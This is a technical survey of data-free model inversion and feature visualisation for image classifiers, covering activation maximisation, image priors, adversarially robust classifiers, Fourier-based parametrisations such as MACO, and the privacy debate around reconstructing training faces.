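# Data-free model inversion and visualisation of features learned by image classifiers

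## What it means to invert an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and gives it a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Inverting the classifier means starting from a high score, or from some other response inside the network, and searching for an image that produces it. Researchers do this to find out what a network has learned, often when they have the network but none of its training images. The images they get depend on both the network and the search method, and much of the literature is about separating these two influences.

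The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three per pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units. A unit is either a single neuron or a channel, which is one small filter repeated across the whole image. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a weighted combination of units called a direction, responds to. The last layer gives the raw class scores, or logits. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes.

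Maximising a class's logit can produce a different image from maximising its softmax probability. If a two-class network gives an image a dog logit of 2 and a cat logit of 0, the probability of "dog" is 88%. Lowering the cat logit to −3 raises that probability above 99% without changing the dog logit. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit. They also tried maximising the probability but found the images less striking. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, see a case for maximising the probability. An image with a high "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, whereas maximising the probability favours features peculiar to one of them. An image made by maximising a logit therefore shows what raises a class's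 score, which may differ from what distinguishes that class from others.

The search usually uses the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would change if that value increased slightly. Training computes gradients in the same way but uses them to adjust the weights. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values step by step in the direction that raises the score, a method called gradient ascent.

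### Four tasks with overlapping names

Class inversion is the search for an image with a high score for a chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues did this with a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Starting from a blank image, they searched for the image I that maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖². Here S_c is the logit of class c, ‖I‖ is the length of the image as a vector, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large pixel values.

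Feature visualisation is the same search carried out for any unit or direction in the network. It is often called activation maximisation, a name that goes back to 2009 work by Erhan, Bengio and others. One could instead pick out the pictures in a large photo collection that activate a unit most. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such pictures are often ambiguous, since a unit activated by a photo of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or the branch. They also note that the top few pictures may show only one of several things the unit responds to.

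Feature inversion tries to reconstruct a particular image from only the activations it produces in some layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, measure the mismatch as ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖², where Φ₀ contains the original image's activations and Φ(x) those of the candidate image x. If a detail is missing from the reconstruction, either the layer did not keep it or the search did not find it. The same framework covers feature visualisation if an inner product that selects one unit replaces the distance, and the rest of the program can stay the same.

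Training image recovery tries to reconstruct the actual images in the training set. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim and colleagues (2022) did this by searching for a set of images that could account for the trained weights. An image that only looks typical of its class is a failure here, though it may be exactly what a researcher wants from class inversion.

"Model inversion" has more than one meaning. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, define it as recovering as much private information as possible about the training set, given a trained model and some prior knowledge, "which may be none". *VITAL* (2025), a paper on feature visualisation, uses the term for methods that show only class-specific information. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) lists activation maximisation as a way of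 reconstructing training data. When a paper reports a successful inversion, it helps to check what its authors compared the picture with.

### Why there is no single answer

A linear classifier, with one weight per pixel and no hidden layers, is enough to see the problem. Take an image of two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and a class with weight vector w = (3, 4). The logit is w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂. (A bias term would shift every score by the same amount and change nothing below.)

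Without a limit on the pixel values, no image is best, because doubling any image with a positive score doubles its score. If we fix the length of the image x at 1, the score is the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and x, which is highest when the two point the same way. The best image is then w divided by its length, (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8), and it scores 5.

The vector (4, −3) is orthogonal to w, so it scores 12 − 12 = 0. Adding it to the best image gives (4.6, −2.2), which still scores 13.8 − 8.8 = 5. Adding ten times as much gives (40.6, −29.2), which also scores 5. The classifier does not distinguish between these images, and only the limit on length, which the researcher chose, rules out the last two. If the researcher had instead let each pixel range from −1 to 1, the best image would have been (1, 1), with a score of 7. This uniform patch no longer shows the heavier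 weight on the second pixel. In this linear case, the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues leads to the image w/(2λ), so λ changes only the contrast of the pattern set by w.

This freedom grows with the number of pixels. An image of d pixels has d − 1 independent directions orthogonal to w, and if there are k classes and none of the k logits may change, at least d − k directions remain. For example, a linear classifier that tells 40 people apart from images of 10,304 pixels leaves at least 10,264 directions. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) calls these directions the "rejected signal space" of a layer. Its method works backwards through a network, drawing random samples from that space to make candidate outputs for the previous layer.

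Deep networks are not linear, but the score is approximately linear near any given image, with the gradient at that image taking the place of w. Many small changes therefore still hardly affect the score, though which ones depends on the image. The layers also discard information. A common kind of unit sets every negative input to zero, so −1 and −5 give the same output. Some of this loss is useful, since a network that recognises a fox in any light has to drop information about the light. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore treat the answer to feature inversion as a set of images with the same activations. They show four different reconstructions of one photograph from the 1,000 numbers in a network's last layer.

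*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) describes inversion as usually ill-posed, meaning that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may not vary continuously with the output. The usual remedy is to add a preference for some solutions over others. In image inversion this preference is the prior, which is whatever a method adds to make its images look natural. Nguyen and colleagues note that without a prior, the search often ends in unrecognisable high-frequency noise that the network still classifies as, say, "bell pepper".

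Recovering training images has the same problem. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that, for two-layer networks, infinitely many other "training sets" satisfy the conditions of Haim and colleagues' method equally well, and some are arbitrarily far from the true one. Their proof requires the training images to leave some directions of the input space unused, much as in the two-pixel example.

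### How much data a "data-free" method uses

A method is data-free if it uses the trained network but none of its training images. Such methods can still depend on data in quite different ways.

The strictest methods use the weights and a hand-written rule, such as a limit on the length of the image vector or a penalty for rough, noisy pictures. The rule reflects general knowledge about photographs, and someone has to choose its strength, but it does not use a dataset.

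Other methods also use batch-norm statistics, the running means and variances of activations that many networks record during training. These come in the same file as the weights, so using them requires no extra access. However, they summarise the training images, and a picture that matches them may reflect that summary more than anything the classifier uses to decide. Simonyan and colleagues also used training data, though to a lesser extent. After optimising each image, they added the mean image of the training set to it, so part of the overall colour in their published pictures comes directly from the data.

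A third group of methods takes a prior from other data. Fang and colleagues credit the first recovery of colour images from deeper networks to a method that trained a generator (a network that produces images) on publicly available pictures. *FeatInv* (2025) does feature inversion with a pretrained diffusion model, a type of generator that makes images by removing noise in steps. The results look much better, but *VITAL* objects that it becomes unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. The generator may also have learned from the same data as the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues say that an advantage of synthesis is that a person with a strong prior can run it without access to the training set, but the generator they describe and the classifier they apply it to were both trained on ImageNet.

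The methods furthest from being data-free take reference images from the training set itself. *VITAL*, for example, selects reference images from ImageNet and optimises a random image until the network's internal features for it are distributed like those for the reference images. Needing training images may not matter for a network trained on public photographs, but it rules the method out when the training images are confidential.

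### What people use it for

One use of inversion is to find spurious cues, such as a watermark or a typical background, that a classifier may rely on to score well. The usual test is to run the classifier on images without the cue, which requires a suitable test set and some idea of what to look for. Inversion requires neither in principle, because the cue might appear in the reconstructed image. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) tries to reconstruct the training data as the models perceive it when such shortcuts are present, and *Revealing Model Biases* (2023) evaluates networks using samples recovered with the method of Haim and colleagues. A cue's absence from the reconstruction is weak evidence that the network ignores it, because many images share the same score and the prior may have smoothed the cue away.

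Inversion can also be used to audit models whose training data are private, as medical data usually are. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) describes synthetic tissue images made by maximising a pathology classifier's class logits with its weights fixed. Pathologists labelled both these images and real scans. Because the researchers had real scans for comparison, this was more a trial of the method than an audit, but such a trial is necessary before the method is used for audits.

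Researchers also use inversion to compare what different networks retain. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (2026) ranks four families of image encoder by how well a small trained network can rebuild images from their features. It finds that higher spatial resolution and image-centred training objectives both improve reconstruction.

Inversion also has a more practical use, which is to train a compressed copy of a network without the original data. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) makes synthetic images from the trained network for this purpose. The images are judged by how well the copy performs, so they may work well even if no person could recognise them.

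### Interpretability and privacy research

The interpretability line is the older of the two. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat and found a cell in its visual cortex that fired for edges at a certain angle. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the work on artificial networks to Linden and others, around 1990. By 2016 the literature was large enough to classify. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) groups activation maximisation and feature inversion under "input reconstruction".

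*Privacy Preserving Properties* (2025) describes network inversion as an interpretability tool that later proved able to expose sensitive training samples. That order is roughly right, although research on inversion as a privacy attack had a separate origin. According to Fang and colleagues, it began in 2014 with a model that predicted doses of the drug warfarin. The attackers knew some facts about a patient, tried each possible value of a genetic marker, and kept the most probable one, an exhaustive search that would be infeasible for an image.

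Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used gradient descent on the pixels to invert a face classifier. Given a person's name, their algorithm starts from a blank image and takes up to 5,000 steps to reduce 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for that name. This is the same class inversion that Simonyan and colleagues performed, except that it uses the probability instead of a penalised logit.

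The inversion method was tested on classifiers that recognise 40 people, trained on seven greyscale photographs of each. Online workers saw a reconstructed face and had to pick the person out of five photographs or answer that the person was not there. For the simplest classifier, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the person was present. Two classifiers with hidden layers gave fainter or blurrier faces, and workers were right less often.

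That simplest classifier is linear up to the softmax, with one weight vector for each of the 40 people. The gradient of its probabilities is a weighted sum of these vectors, so a search that starts from a blank image can only produce a weighted sum of them, and the recovered face is in effect a picture of the weights. If the search had started from a photograph, the result would also have kept the component of the photograph orthogonal to the 40 vectors.

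Researchers disagree about whether this violates anyone's privacy. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, argues that such attacks produce representatives of a class, which resemble the training images only when all members of the class look alike, as ten photographs of one person do. Against a gender classifier, the same kind of attack produces a generic female face, and nobody could tell from it whether a particular woman was in the training set. The design of the face experiment fits this reading, because the photographs workers saw of the right person were not among the training images. The workers recognised the person, which is enough to worry that person, but this does not mean the attack recovered a training image.

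Work on feature inversion is divided in the same way. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* treats a good reconstruction as a sign of informative features, while *What Your Features Reveal* (2026) treats it as a leak in networks split across two machines. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) acknowledges that model inversion is related to feature visualisation but separates the two because their objectives differ. Naseem, Ye and Qi (2026), in *Complex & Intelligent Systems*, treat the two as a single operation with beneficial and harmful uses. They call it "feature inversion", using the term much more broadly than it is used above.

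That seems right as a description of the algorithm, but it leaves out how the usefulness of a prior depends on the goal. An attacker who wants a recognisable face benefits from a generator trained on thousands of other faces, and need not care which details the generator supplied as long as the likeness is good. For someone trying to learn what the classifier responds to, details supplied by the generator are errors, and they are harder to spot when they are more realistic.

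## Optimising pixels towards a class or a neuron

Activation maximisation starts from an image with nothing in it and changes the pixels until a chosen score, such as a class logit or the activation of a unit, is high. The procedure is short:

1. Take a starting image x, usually random noise or uniform grey.
2. Run the network on x and compute the chosen score a(x).
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient ∂a/∂x.
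4. Replace x with x + ε ∂a/∂x, where ε is a small step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of steps or once the score passes a threshold.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. With ε = 0.1, every step adds (0.3, 0.4) to the image and 2.5 to the score, so the score grows without limit. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so each step needs a new pass through the network, and the search may settle at a local maximum. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 300 steps, which took a few minutes on an ordinary processor for a deep layer.

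### Why the plain search returns noise

On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, this loop raises the score easily, but the image fills with high-frequency noise, patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that even careful tuning of the step size does not prevent this. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit genuinely detects also appears, but the noise dominates.

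Part of the cause is the number of pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in an image moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score. Each change is too small to notice, but together they raise the score by roughly 0.01 times the sum of the 150,528 gradient magnitudes. A smooth shape requires neighbouring pixels to move together, which loses some of that gain wherever their gradients have opposite signs.

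The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many layers shrink the image by applying their filters only at every second or fourth position, or by keeping only the largest value in each small block. According to Olah and colleagues, each of these layers creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back towards the pixels. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

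Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured roughly how many dimensions such images vary in. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 values. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient of a class's log-probability and stopped once the classifier gave that class a probability above 90%. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal axes of the set. The ratio is 1 if the images differ along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in all directions.

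For a standard network the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The first figure is high partly because the search stops after a short move and so keeps most of its starting noise, and pure noise has a ratio close to 3,072. A short move is enough because almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat". The search therefore succeeds while the picture is still noisy, long before anything like a cat has formed.

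The same closeness would explain adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a school bus image that a network labels "ostrich" after a small change. The loop above produces adversarial examples if it starts from a photograph, so they differ from noisy class inversions mainly in the starting image.

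In a sense the noise is a correct answer, since the researcher asked for a high-scoring image and got one. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that a classifier's behaviour is essentially unspecified away from natural images, and of little interest there because people apply classifiers to natural images. This justifies adding a prior, but the optimisation then searches for the highest-scoring image among those that look natural, and each prior defines "natural" differently.

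### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

With a penalty R(x), the search maximises a(x) − R(x), and step 4 becomes x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x. The simplest choice is the squared norm that Simonyan and colleagues used, R(x) = λ Σ xᵢ², summed over all pixel values. Its gradient is 2λx, so at each step the penalty shrinks every value towards zero by the same fraction. This suppresses extreme values and biases the picture towards low contrast. Nguyen and colleagues show that using this penalty amounts to assuming that images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the mean image.

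The squared norm does nothing specific about noise, because it ignores where the pixels are. A row of four pixels with a single edge, (1, 1, −1, −1), and a row that alternates, (1, −1, 1, −1), both have a squared norm of 4. Total variation looks at differences between neighbours instead:

R(x) = Σ [ (x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))² ]^(β/2)

Here v and u are the row and column of a pixel, and the sum runs over all positions and colour channels. With β = 2, the penalty is 4 for the row with one edge and 12 for the alternating row.

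The exponent β determines how much larger the penalty is for a sharp edge than for a gradual one. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 in a single jump, the penalty along that row is 1 for any β. If it rises in four equal steps, the penalty is still 1 when β = 1, but only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 when β = 2, so a higher exponent favours blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. They chose β = 2, which removed the spikes but softened the picture.

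They also asked 13 people to compare feature inversions made with no penalty, a weak penalty or a strong penalty, from several layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Using at least a weak penalty always made the content easier to understand, and the strong penalty worked best for very deep layers. The experiment measured how readable the pictures were, not whether they showed the network's features correctly.

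Blurring the image slightly at every step has much the same effect as penalising total variation. The update becomes r(x) + ε ∂a/∂x, where r is the blur. Olah and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to a squared penalty on each frequency in the image, weighted differently for each, and that it discourages edges as well as noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, works slightly better. Other researchers blur the gradient instead of the image. This slows the growth of fine patterns without preventing it, and is similar to building the image from waves.

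Another method is to randomly shift, scale or rotate the image a little before each step, so that over many steps the search maximises the average score of all these versions. A noise pattern that must line up exactly with the network's sampling grid loses its effect when it moves by a pixel, but an eye or a wheel does not. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5% either way, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi use only shifts, and show that these give larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" class in AlexNet.

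This does not penalise edges themselves, as blurring does, but it disadvantages features that depend on an exact position, size or angle. For example, a unit that responded only to lines within a degree of vertical would be visualised poorly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive optimisation often produces high-frequency artifacts and uses the transformations of Olah and colleagues to avoid them.

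None of these priors constrains the layout of a whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that contain several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or the search may produce the scattering, because adding another patch of skin raises the score more easily than assembling a whole pepper. Researchers have tried concentrating the changes near the centre of the image, which assumes a particular composition, and starting from an average of training photographs, which makes the method depend on the training data again.

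### What the choice of target changes

When the target is a single neuron at one position, optimisation changes only the part of the image that feeds into that neuron. When the target is a whole channel, the objective includes the same filter's activations at every position, so the pattern can repeat across the image. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. The popular DeepDream pictures come from maximising the sum of squares of all activations in a layer, which strengthens whatever the layer already responds to in the starting image.

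For classes, the choice between logit and probability also affects how well the search runs. If p is the probability of class c, and aⱼ and pⱼ are the logit and probability of class j, then

∂p/∂x = p (∂a_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x)

The gradient of a class probability p is p times the gradient of log p. In a network with 1,000 classes, p may be around 0.001 for a noise image, which makes the gradient of p a thousand times smaller than that of log p. The weak results that Simonyan and colleagues got from maximising probabilities may therefore be due to a numerical problem rather than a reason to prefer logits. Nguyen and colleagues report that maximising log p works well, but the results they cite used a generator as the prior. Olah and colleagues tried a similar trick when optimising pixels and saw no improvement, so the logit remains the safer choice for pixel search.

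The target can also be a direction, meaning a combination of units. Olah and colleagues added a unit that responds to black and white to one that responds to mosaics, and optimising an image for the sum produced a black-and-white mosaic. They found that images optimised for random directions often look meaningful, though less often than images optimised for single units.

Researchers can also look for a direction that represents a named concept, usually by training a simple classifier on the network's activations. *Probing the Probes* maximises f(x)·v / ‖f(x)‖, where f(x) contains the activations of a layer and v is the concept's direction. Dividing by the length of f(x) prevents the search from raising the score by scaling up all the activations together. Images for "boat" contained less water, and images for "car" less road, when the direction came from a segmentation-based method rather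 than a classifier. The background in these images therefore reflects how the researcher found the direction as much as it reflects the network.

### How the method developed

The networks that Erhan and colleagues visualised in 2009 learned without labels, so nobody knew in advance which unit, if any, represented a given object. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by applying the method to a classifier trained with labels, where each output corresponds to a known class. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the total-variation penalty and the idea of restricting the search to natural-looking images, at first only for feature inversion. Mordvintsev and others at Google introduced random shifts in 2015.

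In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined random transformations with describing the image as a sum of waves, and applied this method to every channel of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Most of this work concerned convolutional networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, remain harder to visualise.

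### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples

All these remedies act during the search. In 2019 a group at MIT showed that adversarial training can make them largely unnecessary. Each step of this training searches for the small change to each image that raises the classifier's loss most, then adjusts the weights to classify the changed images correctly. Formally, the training minimises the average of max L(x + δ, y) over the training set, where L is the loss, x is an image, y is its label, and the maximum is over all changes δ whose length ‖δ‖ is at most ε. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) sets ε to 3 for its ImageNet model. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that length moves each value by less than 0.01.

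A two-pixel example shows why adversarial training could improve inversion. If every image of class A is (1, 0.1), every image of class B is (−1, −0.1), and a positive score means A, then the weights (1, 10) classify both correctly, with scores of 2 and −2. But a change of length 0.2 in the worst direction lowers the score of A by 0.2 × √101 ≈ 2.01, enough to misclassify it. The weights (1, 0.1) give A a score of only 1.01, but a change of the same length lowers it by at most about 0.2. Ordinary training could end with either classifier, whereas adversarial training with a limit of 0.2 rules out (1, 10). Inverting (1, 10) gives an image dominated by the faint second pixel, while inverting (1, 0.1) gives an image proportional to A itself.

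Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50. They maximised single units in the layer before the logits, starting from noise or random photographs and using no penalty or transformation. With the standard network, the activation rose but the image often still looked like its starting point. With the robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable concept, such as stripes, from different starting points, and this concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

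Feature inversion showed the same contrast. Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph until its activations matched those of a target image. The photograph could look almost unchanged when the activations matched in the standard network, but it had to resemble the target for them to match in the robust one. This held even for targets from classes outside the training set.

Santurkar and colleagues made class images by following the gradient of the loss for 60 steps. Their classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, yet the images were detailed and varied. The images scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels images confidently, while BigGAN, then a leading image generator, scored 233. They did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that is lower when the overall statistics of synthetic images are closer to those of real ones, scoring 36.0 against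 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other classifiers, so the high Inception Score is weak evidence of realism.

Their method is not strictly data-free either. Each search started from a random blur drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the class's training images, so some of the colour and layout was there from the start. The unit images of Engstrom and colleagues are better evidence on this point because some started from plain noise.

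Engstrom and colleagues say that their visualisations come entirely from the model, with no added bias. That is fair for the robust network, but the prior has only moved into the training, which produces a different network. Using this method to study a standard classifier requires retraining it, which needs the training data and changes the features under study. For image synthesis, *MAGIC* (2022) proposes a mildly robust classifier as a compromise that keeps more of the accuracy.

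Robust training does not guarantee that a classifier learns sensible features. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier on horses and zebras, limiting the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. Turning a zebra into a horse did not work as expected, and the network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. This association was visible in the resulting image, which makes the result useful to anyone looking for spurious cues.

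### Why robust training helps, and how far

The two main explanations, which can both be true, are that robust networks have better gradients, so the search goes in more sensible directions, and that they keep more information about the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) separated the two by training a generator to rebuild images from the logits without using the classifier's input gradients. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions, and 76.5% of the time they judged the one from the robust network closer to the original. The test was small, and the generator learned from ImageNet, but the result suggests that better gradients are not the only reason.

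*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same image-dependent amount to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the probabilities. Adversarial training constrains the gradient of the loss, because the attack follows that gradient. This supports the search of Santurkar and colleagues, which uses the loss. A shift common to all logits would not be constrained, so maximising a single logit is less protected, even in a robust network.

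Recent work confirms the effect in other settings. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends it to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Feature inversions from different random starts kept the content of the original image, though some were mirrored. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that the gradients used for inversion generally show more recognisable structure in more robust face classifiers. In the adversarially trained models, they trace the eyes, nose and mouth. This is a privacy problem because training a model to resist adversarial examples makes it easier to invert.

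In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250, compared with 10 for real photographs. In one network that withstood attack on 71% of test images, searches from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but most other classes still looked like noise. A network that withstood attack on 43% produced nothing recognisable. These searches stopped at 90% confidence, whereas Santurkar and colleagues started from class-coloured blurs and took a fixed 60 steps, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results.

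A classifier may divide images into classes differently from people even when the pictures made from it are recognisable. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generator to make 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study agreed with people about half the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

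The figure of one half partly reflects the experiment's design. The two classifiers always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each answer, and the average over all four had to be 50%. The experiment could have shown one classifier doing clearly better than the rest, but it did not. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time.

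Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only within a small distance of natural images. Inversion usually goes much further. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 3 units, but their search could move up to 40 units from a starting image that was only a blur.

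## Building the image from waves or from several scales

Penalties and random transformations change the score that a pixel search maximises. A researcher can instead keep the score and change the numbers that describe the image, for example by writing it as a sum of waves and adjusting the strength of each wave. This choice of numbers, called a parametrisation, can greatly change the resulting picture even when the numbers can still describe every possible image.

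### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Let x be the list of pixel values and z a list of coefficients, with x = Bz. Each column of the matrix B is a picture, and its coefficient sets how much of that picture to add. If g = ∂a/∂x is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives Bᵀg as the gradient with respect to the coefficients. A step of size ε therefore changes z by εBᵀg, and changes the image by

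Δx = ε BBᵀ g

A pixel search would have moved the image by εg, so under plain gradient ascent the new coordinates affect the search only through BBᵀ. If the columns of B form an orthonormal basis (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), BBᵀ is the identity matrix and the search takes the same path as a pixel search. The waves of the Fourier transform form such a basis, up to an overall constant, so describing an image by waves does not by itself change the path.

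Scaling the coefficients makes each gradient step change low-frequency waves more than high-frequency ones. A wave of frequency f goes from bright to dark and back f times across the image. If the researcher multiplies each wave's coefficient by 1/f before building the image, the factor enters twice, once when the gradient passes back to the coefficient and once when the new coefficient goes into the image. The wave therefore changes 1/f² times as much as it would without the scaling. For the same gradient, a wave of frequency 10 changes 100 times less than a wave of frequency 1.

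For example, the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has gradient (3, 4), which is the sum of a uniform part, 3.5 × (1, 1), and a difference between the pixels, −0.5 × (1, −1). If we halve the coefficient of the difference, that part moves a quarter as far, and each step goes in the direction (3.375, 3.625). The score rises almost as fast, by 24.6 per unit of ε instead of 25, but the picture is now almost uniform. Since a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, a search from a blank image will produce a multiple of (3.375, 3.625) however long it runs.

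Most visualisation code uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each coefficient's step by a running measure of its recent gradient size, so all coefficients move by similar amounts. With Adam, changing to an orthonormal basis does affect the path, because Adam equalises the step sizes of the waves instead of the pixels. The 1/f scaling also applies only once, so the amplitude of the wave of frequency 10 changes about a tenth as much as that of the wave of frequency 1.

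Olah and colleagues introduced the scaled version to feature visualisation in 2017, running Adam for 2,560 steps. They wanted coordinates in which natural images are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, which often makes optimisation easier. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, in much the same way all over the image, which makes the Fourier coefficients uncorrelated. The strength of the waves in a typical photograph falls roughly as 1/f, so scaling by 1/f evens them out. The three colour channels remain correlated, and Olah and colleagues removed this correlation by measuring it on the training set. The measurement is only a three-by-three matrix, but it means that their colours are not independent of the training images.

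They could not tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggested that the search was slow and had not finished. But the scaling reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) explain how the end point can change. A deep network's score has many local maxima, and with new coordinates, more starting points lead to some of them and fewer lead to others.

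The technique is still in use. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses it to picture a hidden class in a classifier, with a parameter α that controls how steeply the scaling falls with frequency and so partly determines how smooth the hidden class looks. By the derivation above, moving to the frequency domain alone cannot suppress noise or change which maximum the search reaches under plain gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* credits the move with the first effect and possibly the second, but these effects must come from the scaling or optimiser used with it.

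### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Even when slowed, the fine waves still grow if the gradient keeps pushing them in the same direction, as it does on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

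Their remedy, MACO, splits each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude r, the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. The magnitudes stay fixed and the search changes only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}) ) ) ]

F⁻¹ turns the waves into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over transformations. The procedure runs as follows:

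1. Draw every phase at random between −π and π.
2. Build the image, add noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value, and enlarge a random crop covering about a quarter of the picture.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the phases, and update them.
4. Repeat for 256 steps, adding up the sizes of the pixel gradients along the way.

The sums from the last step make a transparency map, which fades out the areas where the gradients were small. The map needs no extra gradient computation, because the gradient has to pass through the pixels anyway to reach the phases.

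Fel and colleagues fix the magnitude of each frequency at its average over a set of natural images, in practice ImageNet, which was also the training set for the networks they study. MACO as published is therefore data-free only in a loose sense, although these averages are a much cruder summary of the data than batch-norm statistics, and another large collection of photographs would probably give nearly the same values. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which modifies a real photograph to strengthen a feature, uses a variant that takes the magnitudes from that photograph instead.

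Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes by citing experiments in which people were more sensitive to phase than to magnitude. The literature is less uniform than this suggests. In the title of one of the five works they cite, Guyader and others (2004) call rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process", where amplitude means magnitude.

A fixed magnitude also restricts what a picture can show. Every MACO image has the same total contrast and the same amount of fine detail, whether the class is a zebra or a lakeside. If a network responds to stripes of a particular width, MACO cannot strengthen those stripes across the whole picture. It can only align the waves so that they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation, especially one of a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

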